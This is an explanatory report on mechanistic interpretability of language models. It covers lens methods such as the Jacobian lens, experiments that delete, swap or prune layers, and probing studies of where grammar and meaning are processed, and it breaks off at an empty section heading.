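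The tuned lens predicted the depth of this change well in three of the models. Gupta and colleagues took the predicted depth to be the first layer at which the valid options filled all the top ranks. In Llama 3 8B, this layer came after the model's behaviour had already changed, because "neutral", which was not an option, and lower-case versions of the letters still held some of the top ranks.

The patch shows at which layer the vector at the answer position starts to determine which set of options the model uses, but not at which layer the model selects A or B. To find that layer, one could patch between two exam questions with different correct letters and see from which layer onwards the answer follows the inserted vector.

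### Difficult tokens and rare tokens

Some tokens become the top prediction at much earlier layers than others. Gupta and colleagues found the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked the model's final prediction highest. For determiners such as "the", this was around layer 5 of 32 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, it was closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top-ranked token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction if that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark.

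They also asked for facts whose answers are one, two or three tokens long. One-token answers first became the top prediction around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, while the first token of a longer answer did so at about layer 25 in both. The remaining tokens became the top prediction at earlier layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the three tokens of an answer like "New York City" did so at about layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. Once "New" is in the text, "York" is much easier to predict.

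These averages include only correct answers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, the later tokens still tended to appear at earlier layers than the first token, but longer answers no longer needed more layers than one-token answers. Starting a long answer therefore does not always require extra layers.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more of their depth for harder predictions. For parts of speech, however, difficulty is hard to separate from frequency. If the lens ranks "the" first by default, a determiner will appear to be predicted early whenever "the" turns out to be right, even if later layers did substantial computation to rule out alternatives. Gupta and colleagues obtained similar results when they measured the last time a token entered the top ranks instead of the first. This measure ignores a token's brief earlier appearances in the top ranks, but it still counts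 a default guess that was never displaced as an early prediction.

A copying task keeps the difficulty closer to constant. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models sequences such as A B C D … A B C, which the model has to continue with D. They varied only the frequency of the tokens. For each of four frequency bands, they searched for a small set of connections between components that is enough to do the task. The sets for rare tokens were systematically larger, but the connections found for one band also worked for the others.

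Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore found no reliable evidence that the models copy rare tokens by a different mechanism. But a single mechanism could still take more layers to rank a rare token first if that token starts further behind the leading token. Suppose copying adds 1 to the correct token's score at every layer. A common token that starts 2 points behind the leader would overtake it after three layers, and a rare token that starts 8 points behind would need nine.

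The depth at which a word reaches first place may thus partly reflect how low it started in the ranking. Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that models tend to need later layers to classify examples that take many training steps to learn. Rarity might contribute to both delays, but so could difficulty.

### Three bands in Claude

The Jacobian lens gives different results in the middle layers, because it can show words the model is not about to write. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". It switched to "edly", the next token the model had to copy, only in the final layers.

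They examined 25 evenly spaced layers, which they numbered from 0 to 100 so that the numbers express relative depth in per cent. Four statistics suggested a division into three bands, with boundaries at about 38 and 92:

| Statistic | Up to about 38 | About 38 to 92 | After about 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top lens tokens include the model's next token | Near zero for most of the band | Rises slowly | Jumps |
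| Excess kurtosis of the scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same token stays on top at nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Effective dimension of the lens's directions | Low | High | Rises again |

Excess kurtosis is the average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴ minus 3, where x is a score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. It is zero for a bell curve and large if a few words score far above the rest. The directions in the last row, one for each token in the vocabulary, are those in which a layer embedding must point for that token to get a high score. CKA between the directions at different layers showed the same three blocks.

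The boundaries are less sharp than they appear in the table. Neighbouring sampled layers are about four points apart, which exaggerates any jump. In some models, the transition was more gradual or the middle band was further subdivided. Gurnee and colleagues compare the middle band to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

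Interventions show that the model uses some of what the lens finds in the middle band. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in this band. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a more systematic test, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the vectors for such concepts into a part that a few lens directions can reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping this part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at equal strength.

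However, most next-token predictions don't depend on these words. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position in the middle band. This changed the model's predictions far less on ordinary text than on questions that require an unwritten intermediate step, where heavy removal reduced accuracy to almost zero. The words the lens ranks highest in the middle band therefore often contribute to a later answer, and the next token's absence from the top ranks is weak evidence of how far its prediction has progressed.

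### Is the first band really empty?

In the first third of the network, the lens mostly returns noise. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that either the layer embeddings there contain nothing a linear method could read as words, or the Jacobian lens fails to find it. The statistics in the table can't show which is true, because they all come from the lens. The low effective dimension is a particular concern because if the lens's directions for different words nearly coincide, the lens can hardly separate those words, whatever the layer embedding contains.

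They therefore looked for a change at the same depth without using the lens. They took 16 pairs of country names that are single tokens, and placed a mixture of the two input embeddings into 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". For countries A and B, the mixed input embedding is

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

With α = 0 the model receives B, with α = 1 it receives A, and with α = 0.5 it receives a vector halfway between them. Gurnee and colleagues raised α from 0 to 1 and measured where the vector at that position lay between the two unmixed cases after each layer:

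share of A = (h_α − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

If a layer passed the mixture on unchanged, the share would equal α. In early layers, the share increased roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed near 0 until α reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to nearly 1. Because the threshold differed from trial to trial, the researchers aligned the curves at their thresholds before combining them. Without this step, an average could look smooth even if every trial had a sharp jump.

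The jump was about equally sharp at all later depths. If every layer had sharpened the response a little, the jump would probably have become steadily steeper towards the end. This is good evidence that something in the model changes near layer 38, where the lens's output first becomes readable. For inputs exactly in the middle, the responses to individual sentences also tended to fall on one side or the other.

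But this does not show that the earlier layers lack content that could be put into words. The lens began to find the country after a few layers when the name was unmixed, so it can detect some content there, though when two names were evenly mixed, neither country ranked highly until about layer 38. An embedding halfway between France and China also never occurs in normal text, and a model may handle it differently from an ordinary ambiguous word. The test examines how the model resolves a token to one identity, which is only one of the things that could happen at the boundary.

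### What averaging the derivatives leaves out

Two mathematical analyses from 2026 give reasons to expect problems in early layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average Jacobian is identical to the matrix from a least-squares regression if the layer embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution. The regression predicts the average of the present and later final vectors from a layer embedding.

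The function f(h) = h³, whose slope at h is 3h², illustrates the condition. If h follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the slope of the regression line are both 3. If h is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the regression line runs through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and has a slope of 1. In this case, the average derivative overstates the difference in output between the two inputs by a factor of three.

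In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the error from non-Gaussian inputs was largest in early layers and shrank towards the output. The error from curvature, which no linear map can remove, followed the same pattern. They attribute the failure of early readouts to these errors. Their formula for the total error is doubtful because it adds the squared difference between two slopes to a squared output error without first weighting it by the spread of the inputs. Taken separately, both errors still shrink with depth, and it makes sense that a single linear map replaces thirty layers less well than three. Yan and colleagues describe the work as in progress.

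Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that layer embeddings are notoriously far from Gaussian because of their outliers, so the match with regression is a poor guide to what the lens does. They ask instead which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they write the strength with which the lens responds as a product:

‖J v‖ = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c

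Here a is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final vectors. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor ρ_τ is high if the effect points the same way at different later positions, and ρ_c is high if it points the same way in different texts. Suppose a change along one direction moves the output by 3 in half of all texts and by −3 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens misses it. A direction that always moves the output by 1 would show up, even though its effect in any given text is a third as large.

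The theory helps explain one of the four statistics, the persistence of the lens's words from token to token. The lens averages over later positions, which favours content with a lasting effect, such as the topic of a passage. This can't be the whole explanation, because the lens averages in the same way at every layer but finds persistent words mainly in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues also computed versions with effects on the present position only, with fixed attention patterns, and with different numbers of texts, and they report that their qualitative results held up.

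It also suggests how early layers could contain usable information that the lens misses. If later layers process an early feature differently depending on the context, its effects may cancel in the average. The noise in the first band would then mean that early features have no fixed translation into words, not that they are absent. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the method to models that run the same layers repeatedly. It argues similarly, in the lens's favour, that even the lens's failures can reveal something about the architecture, because its matrix comes from the model itself and not from fitting the output.

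So far, Ostrow and colleagues have tested their predictions only on toy models. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three hidden variables, and varied how long each variable persisted, how fast it changed, or how consistently the tokens encoded it. The lens mostly ranked the variables in the order the theory predicted. Their formula starts the average at the next position, whereas the original lens includes the current position. This difference may matter, because when Yan and colleagues left out effects on the same position in Qwen3-8B, the lens became worse at both predicting the next token and finding intermediate concepts.

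The lens's results also depend on which positions are included in the average. A small proportion of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect, and Yan and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest 20% made the lens more sensitive. On six tasks with known intermediate concepts, such a concept was among the top ten words at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, compared with 18.7 for the original lens. Keeping only the strongest 1% reduced the average to 16.5. The lens's failure to show a concept at a given depth can therefore be partly due to how the lens was built.

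### Evidence from open models

Anthropic tested the method on its own Claude models and released the code. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia has since published Jacobian lenses for dozens of open models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, used one to repeat the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has".

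With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. For the same model and prompt, the intermediate concept appeared at a relative depth of about 0.6 with the Jacobian lens and 0.8 with the logit lens. This is a single example, but it supports the claim that the Jacobian lens can recover intermediate steps earlier.

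The results for Qwen3-8B fit a short final band. Yan and colleagues counted the consecutive layers, going back from the last, at which the Jacobian lens's top guess was the true next token. The average was 0.94, with zero for every token that the last layer got wrong. Neither they nor *J-Space* measured the four statistics that define the bands, so the boundaries at 38 and 92 still rest on Anthropic's measurements of Claude.

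## What happens when layers are removed, swapped or repeated?

A lens shows which words a layer embedding favours, but not what the model would lose without the layer that produced it. Researchers test this by removing a layer, moving it or running it twice, then comparing the model's output with the original. Many models still make most of the same predictions. Some researchers conclude that these models waste much of their depth, but the evidence only partly supports this.

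### Why the model still runs

In a network without a running sum, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so removing one would give the next a completely unfamiliar input. In a transformer, the next layer still receives the rest of the running sum. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, write this sum in a form that shows each layer's input:

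h(L) = h(0) + f₁(h(0)) + f₂(h(1)) + … + f_L(h(L−1))

Here f_l is everything that layer l adds. Deleting layer l removes this term and changes the input to every later layer. If h(l) is close to h(l−1), the later terms should change little. Deleting an early layer affects more layers than deleting a late one, so Gromov and colleagues expected deep layers to be easier to remove.

The two-layer model from the start of this report illustrates both effects. Suppose layer 2's attention always adds (0, 0, 1), but layer 2's MLP adds (0, 1, 0) only if the second entry, which layer 1 sets to 1, is positive.

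| Layers run | Final vector | Score of "blick" | Score of "dax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (original) | (1, 2, 1) | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1.22 | 0.00 |
| 2, 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 2 | (1, 3, 2) | 0.46 | 1.39 |

Without layer 1, the model loses both that layer's output and the part of layer 2's output that depends on it. Swapping the layers loses only the dependent part. Running layer 2 twice widens the gap between the two words from 0.71 to 0.93.

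### Deleting or swapping a single layer

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models in turn, or swapped it with the next one, without retraining. On a million tokens of text, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some neighbouring layers depend little on each other's output.

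This range evidently excludes the first layer. Deleting or swapping it ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but not in GPT-2.

Changing 5% to 28% of predictions is still a lot for a model that writes one token at a time. If each token had an independent 5% chance of changing, a 20-token sentence would stay the same only 36% of the time. At 28%, it would stay the same about once in 700 attempts. Many of the changes may be harmless, such as one synonym for another, but a score for single tokens doesn't distinguish these from harmful changes.

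The first layer is the only one that received raw input embeddings during training, which explains why the others work so badly without it. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding matrix and state that it depends only on the current token. Strictly, that is true only of the first MLP in models like Pythia, where attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input. The first layer's attention also reads other positions.

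### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues also measured CKA between layers and found blocks of similar ones. Based on these blocks and the uneven damage, they proposed that a model works in four stages. They looked for further evidence in 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The first stage is detokenisation, in which attention combines the pieces of a word or name. Early attention heads put much more weight on the few preceding tokens than later heads do. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B copies information from the earlier pieces of words like "circumnavigate" to the last piece.

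The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model builds a representation of the text's meaning. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. The logit lens gave very uncertain predictions in the early and middle layers. They interpret this as evidence that the model is not yet using these features for prediction, but the logit lens can also fail when a layer embedding contains usable information.

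From about the middle of the network, prediction ensembling turns features into candidates for the next token. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Multiplying this direction by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through the network. As their number rises, the logit lens's output quickly approaches the model's final output.

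Lad and colleagues tested whether prediction neurons work together by training probes on their activations to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Probes that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. This is weak evidence that the model combines these neurons as an ensemble, because a trained probe usually improves with more inputs. The probe's task is also easier than the model's, because it has two possible outcomes rather than one for every token in the vocabulary.

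In the last stage, residual sharpening, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and MLP outputs get longer. However, late layers need longer outputs just to affect the residual stream, which is also longer by then. Lad and colleagues took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice in a row. Repeating layers in the second half of the network made predictions more confident. At relative depths of 0.8 to 0.9, it also improved benchmark scores, which is better evidence of useful sharpening than confidence alone.

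Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

### Rearranging the whole middle

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) changed many layers at once, mainly in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B (2023). They kept some layers at each end and altered the block between them, again without retraining. Skipping the block did the most damage. Running its layers in parallel, with the same input for each and their outputs averaged, did less. Reversing the layers did less still, and shuffling them did the least. On average, a shuffle keeps half of all pairs of layers in their original relative order, while a reversal keeps none.

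Replacing every layer in the block with a copy of the central one did the most damage by far. Performance soon fell to chance, well below its level with the block removed. The middle layers can therefore process each other's inputs but do different things with them. Sun and colleagues found that repeating one layer pushed the vectors away from those that later layers normally receive. This doesn't contradict the gains Lad and colleagues saw, since they ran each layer only twice and removed none.

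When M layers run in parallel, the averaged output is

h + (f₁(h) + … + f_M(h)) / M

Feeding the averaged output back through the same layers improved the results, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to M, the number of layers averaged. Sun and colleagues had predicted an improvement because some layers may contribute only after receiving the output of others. But averaging also shrinks each layer's update to 1/M of its usual size, and about M rounds would bring the total back to that size. Adding the updates instead of averaging them would help distinguish these explanations.

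Most of these changes reduced scores furthest on maths word problems (GSM8K) and science exam questions (ARC). Scores fell less on tests of common sense, such as choosing a plausible ending for a passage (HellaSwag). In one example, the model with parallel layers set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 3 × 16.50 as 50.50. Sun and colleagues infer that reasoning depends more on the order of layers than common sense does. A maths solution also needs many correct tokens in a row, so small errors have more chances to spoil it.

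Tolerance for reordering also varies between models. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, but Pythia 6.9B coped less well.

### Pruning the deeper layers

Pruning removes layers for good to make a model cheaper to run. Gromov and colleagues pruned models from 2023 with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block of n layers, they measured how far it turns the vector at the last token of a text:

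d = arccos(cosine between h(l) and h(l+n)) / π

"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" removed the block of consecutive layers with the smallest average angular distance between its input and output, usually deep in the network, and then fine-tuned the model briefly on web text to repair the damage. As more layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat and then suddenly fell to chance. The drop came after removing 45–55% of layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen family.

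After healing, loss on ordinary text rose steadily with every layer removed. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell with any amount of pruning. Accuracy on MMLU held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning first, so long answers alone did not seem to cause the declines. This test was less informative, though, because even the full model scored only about 43%, compared with 69% without written reasoning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge.

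Sun and colleagues found similar results for maths, but they treat HellaSwag as a test of meaning rather than reasoning, and found that performance on it was relatively robust. Both studies' results can be right because they used different interventions, but they don't support a clear division between knowledge and reasoning. Sun and colleagues also describe another pruning study from 2024, *Shortened LLaMA*, in which pruned models became worse at factual questions and long answers, and retraining did not fully restore either ability.

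### Similar vectors do not mean idle layers

Gromov and colleagues chose layers to prune because the vectors before and after them were similar. But vectors in a running sum become similar even if every layer adds something new. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) considers a stream made of equally large, unrelated updates. The stream after m layers is the sum of m updates, and the first l of these also make up the stream after l layers. The CKA similarity between the two is l/m, which is 0.97 for layers 31 and 32.

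They summarise a model's similarities in a single number. Their formula simplifies to

effective depth = 1 / (average CKA over all pairs of layers)

where the average counts each pair in both orders and each layer with itself. The result is 1 if all layers are alike and L if they are all unrelated. For unrelated updates it is 2L/(L + 1), or 1.94 in a 32-layer model, so a value below 2 doesn't mean that the model uses only two layers.

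Fifteen of 16 models, including Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen3.5 models, scored 20% to 44% below this reference value. The gap comes largely from correlations between updates, so the layers overlap somewhat more than the sum itself would produce. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below the reference once the researchers scaled every token's vector to the same length. They explicitly reject the conclusion that a low effective depth means some layers are unused.

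Similarity can also be a poor guide to which layers to skip. Jiang and colleagues did more damage by skipping layers with stable neighbourhoods than by skipping random ones.

### Do deeper models take more steps?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measures a layer's contribution by its effect on later positions in the text. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *From Words to Amino Acids* and extend it to protein models. The researcher skips one layer at every position up to a chosen point, then records how much the embeddings at the remaining positions change in later layers. The skipped layer still runs normally at those remaining positions, so any change there must have come through attention.

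According to Siji and colleagues, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that layers' contributions drop sharply around the middle of the network. Skipping a layer in the second half affected later computation much less than skipping one in the first half. Gahtan and colleagues report that the study, which they say used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, also found that layers in the second half make smaller updates. The study concluded that late layers mostly refine the current prediction and produce few intermediate results for reuse.

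Part of this decline is unavoidable. The last layer's output at one position can't affect any other position, because no attention step follows it, and the layers just below it have very few later layers to influence. But this would produce a gradual decline rather than a sharp drop halfway through the network.

Siji and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of their 26 protein models, including some that fill in hidden amino acids instead of predicting the next one. In the ESM2 family, the pattern was stronger in larger models, which ranged from 35 million to 15 billion parameters. ESM3 was an exception because the weakest effects were mainly in its earliest layers. ProGen3, which activates only part of its network for each token, showed the usual pattern, but it was not stronger in larger models.

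In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) consider three ways extra layers might contribute to a model's accuracy. Each layer might build a higher level of abstraction on the last. The layers might divide a smooth path into small steps, so that more layers follow it more closely. Or many layers might compute noisy versions of the same transformation, with their errors partly cancelling out.

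They first measured the angle by which each layer turns a vector. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers turned 99.6% of tokens by similar amounts, about 26 degrees per layer. The few tokens that hardly turned seem to be mostly the first in each document, where outliers occur. Across Pythia models, the average turn per layer was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. The smaller turns in deeper models are evidence against each extra layer adding a new level. Successive updates were also nearly at right angles, which does not fit a smooth path.

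If the third possibility is right, the part of the loss caused by the layers' errors should halve when the number of layers doubles. If each of L layers contributes (F + e)/L, where F is the shared transformation and e is an error independent of the other layers' errors, the contributions sum to F plus the average error. The mean square of that average shrinks as 1/L. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so this part of the loss should also shrink as 1/L.

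Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 published results from models of different widths and depths, and found that the part of the loss that depended on depth fell as 1/L^(1.2 ± 0.3), where L is the number of layers. They also trained small networks to imitate a 128-layer one. The exponent was near 1 when the 128-layer network's layers had independent random weights. When its layers shared the same weights, which gives a smooth path, the exponent approached 3 with enough training. They conclude that most layers in language models probably reduce error by averaging.

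If the layers are averaging out each other's errors, their updates can be nearly perpendicular only if each one is mostly error. For updates made of a shared part F and an independent error e, the cosine between two updates would be ‖F‖² / (‖F‖² + ‖e‖²), so a cosine of 0.1 means that ‖e‖² is nine times ‖F‖². Averaging over 24 layers would still leave a squared error 38% as large as ‖F‖². The imitation networks show that layers can behave this way, but Liu and colleagues cannot rule out other mechanisms.

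They also say a weaker kind of composition is possible, in which groups of layers perform different steps and the layers within a group average out their errors. To illustrate, they corrupted the name in "The Space Needle is in downtown" in Pythia-12B and restored one layer embedding at a time. Restoring embeddings helped recover "Seattle" in two groups of layers, an earlier one at the landmark's name and a later one near the end of the prompt. A deeper model might have larger groups without having more of them. Current evidence suggests that added depth mostly refines the same steps for the average token.

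### Removable but in use

Removing a layer measures what the model loses after the remaining layers have responded to the change. Suppose a layer normally adds 1 to the correct word's score. If removing it makes a later layer add 0.7 more than usual, the score falls by only 0.3, which understates the removed layer's normal contribution. Lad and colleagues cite earlier studies of this self-repair, in which later layers correct or reduce errors from earlier ones. The final normalisation can also compensate, because it scales up the rest of the residual stream when a large update is missing.

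If layers can stand in for each other, removing several should do more harm than the separate losses suggest. The sudden collapse of MMLU accuracy fits this, since the model manages without many layers until too few remain. (A multiple-choice score can also hide gradual damage until the wrong option overtakes the right one.)

If a model works well without some of its layers only after fine-tuning, known as healing, that is even weaker evidence that the original model didn't use those layers. When Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers except the last, the model did poorly until they fine-tuned it, so the original model had depended on those layers. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost performance. They argue that it mainly repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap and adds no new knowledge. Even so, the remaining layers may learn to compensate during fine-tuning,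 so a healed model's performance doesn't show what the removed layers did.

An average over ordinary text can hide a large drop in accuracy on a small share of tokens. If 2% of tokens require a multi-step inference and removing a layer lowers accuracy on them from 80% to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 1.6 percentage points. The steep losses on maths suggest that this happens in practice, as do the lens experiments on Claude, in which performance fell far more on multi-step questions than on ordinary text. The loss curves and average angles that Liu and colleagues measured have the same limitation, because the rare tokens that need several steps in sequence would hardly affect them.

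### Giving later layers direct access to earlier ones

The attention residuals in Kimi K3 give each step direct access to earlier outputs. Their benefit is small but consistent, which suggests that the plain sum limits what later layers can use. This doesn't show that the model chains more steps together, and researchers would have to repeat the skipping experiments on such a model to find out.

Giving layers direct access to earlier outputs doesn't necessarily remove the redundancy. DenseFormer, a 2024 design that gives layers a weighted average of those outputs, still produced representations similar to an ordinary transformer's, according to Sun and colleagues. In a 12-layer model, Gahtan and colleagues reduced how much of the old vector each layer carried forward. Small reductions left the effective depth unchanged, and reductions large enough to raise it substantially made training fail.

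Liu and colleagues favour recurrent depth, in which a model is trained to run the same layers several times. They cite 2025 work suggesting that such models make better use of hierarchical structure in data. The training is essential, since repeating a single layer damaged Llama 2, which had no such training, more than any other change Sun and colleagues made.

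## Where in the network is a given kind of information processed?

Skipping a layer shows how much worse a model performs without it, but not what kind of information the layer handles. To find out, researchers pick one kind, such as a word's part of speech or the city where a landmark stands, and follow it through the layers. Probes show where researchers can read that information, and interventions show where the model depends on it. The two methods often identify different layers.

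### Grammar before meaning in BERT

Before neural networks, language software usually tagged each word's part of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether the layers of BERT, a Google model that fills in hidden words, follow the same order.

They trained probes for eight labelling tasks. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so anything it learned about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. Since the relevant information may lie in several layers at once, the probe read a weighted mixture of all layers up to layer l. If Δ_l is the rise in its score when layer l joins the mixture, then

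depth centre = (1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + L·Δ_L) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L)

Suppose a probe scores 60 on the input embeddings, 80 when layer 1 is added, still 80 with layer 2, and 90 with layer 3. The gains are 20, 0 and 10, so the depth centre, which is the average layer number weighted by these gains, is 50/30, or 1.67. The closest layer is layer 2, even though adding it didn't improve the score. Tenney and colleagues also computed a depth centre from a probe that used all the layers, weighting each layer number by the mixture weight the probe had learned for that layer.

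Both measures gave the same order in the 24-layer BERT-large. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which words refer to the same thing). The tasks appeared at roughly the same relative depths in the 12-layer BERT-base.

The measures pointed to different layers. For many tasks the score rose most in layers 1 to 7, while the mixture weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that shallow cues are enough to solve the easy examples in early layers. In BERT-base, for instance, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already predicted correctly from the input embeddings. For some tasks about meaning, the mixture weights were nearly uniform. Uniform weights always put the depth centre at the middle of the network, so for these tasks the centre doesn't show where the information is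 processed.

Individual sentences could depart from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had labelled Toronto as the thing being smoked.

### The order depends on the examples

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced these results in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* but disputed the conclusion. Some tasks involve words that are far apart, and the depth centre of several tasks rose when the test included longer distances between words. A task can therefore seem to be processed in later layers just because its test set contains many long-distance examples.

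The lengths of the test examples can reverse the order in which dependencies and names appear to be processed. Suppose the depth centre is 3 for short dependencies and 5 for long ones, and 4 for short names and 6 for long ones. Dependencies come earlier when the lengths match, but in a test set of long dependencies and short names, they come later, at 5 compared with 4 for names. Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal in BERT-base when they compared names spanning 3 to 5 tokens with dependencies spanning 9 or more.

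Varying the mix of lengths can produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks. The measurements therefore exclude most rankings, but leave too many to support one particular pipeline. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, also concluded that the evidence for separate layers of grammar and meaning was inconclusive. They found stronger regularities when they took token positions, random seeds and the probe's training rounds into account.

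A coarser trend has held up better. *BERTnesia* (2021) notes that earlier studies agreed that parts of speech are found in the lower layers but disagreed about where meaning is found. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) trained probes to recognise phrases like "day to day", and they did best on scrambled word orders at layer 9. In decoder-only models, the word-sense probes of Lad and colleagues also did best in the middle layers.

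Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, found a similar progression in Llama and Qwen models with a task that has little to do with grammar. The models had to answer "left" or "right" to nonsense words such as "baf", and all the correct answers reversed at unannounced moments. The lower layers identified the nonsense word. The middle to higher layers represented which rule was in force in a form that carried over from one word to another, mainly in sessions where the model adapted to all words after a single mistake. Training that encouraged this arrangement in the higher layers made such sessions 2.7 times as common, so the arrangement probably helps the model adapt.

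### What a probe learns by itself

A probe might succeed because it has learned the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes can learn this way in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "kettle" might always be tagged 17, and trained probes to predict these tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

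They tested ELMo, a model from before BERT, with two kinds of probe:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

ELMo can't have used the random tags, because Hewitt and Liang invented them after it was trained. The probes still predicted most of the tags correctly, because they identified each word from its vector and had learned which tag went with it. A probe can therefore predict a property that the model doesn't use, as long as the property can be worked out from the vector.

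A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%). But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0), so the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words were easier to recognise there.

Some critics agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to using a control task with random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy for that task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Its prompting method scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests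 suggested the opposite.

More recent studies adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which vectors from a written chain of reasoning would recover the answer when patched in. Vectors from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among vectors at the same position. The AUROC (the probability of ranking a successful vector above an unsuccessful one) of the real probes was higher than that of this control by 0.28 and 0.26 on average.

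*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property, but the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property, such as part of speech, by removing it from the model's vectors and measuring how much word prediction worsened. The drop in accuracy did not correlate with how accurately a probe could read the property.

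### Following one fact through GPT-2 XL

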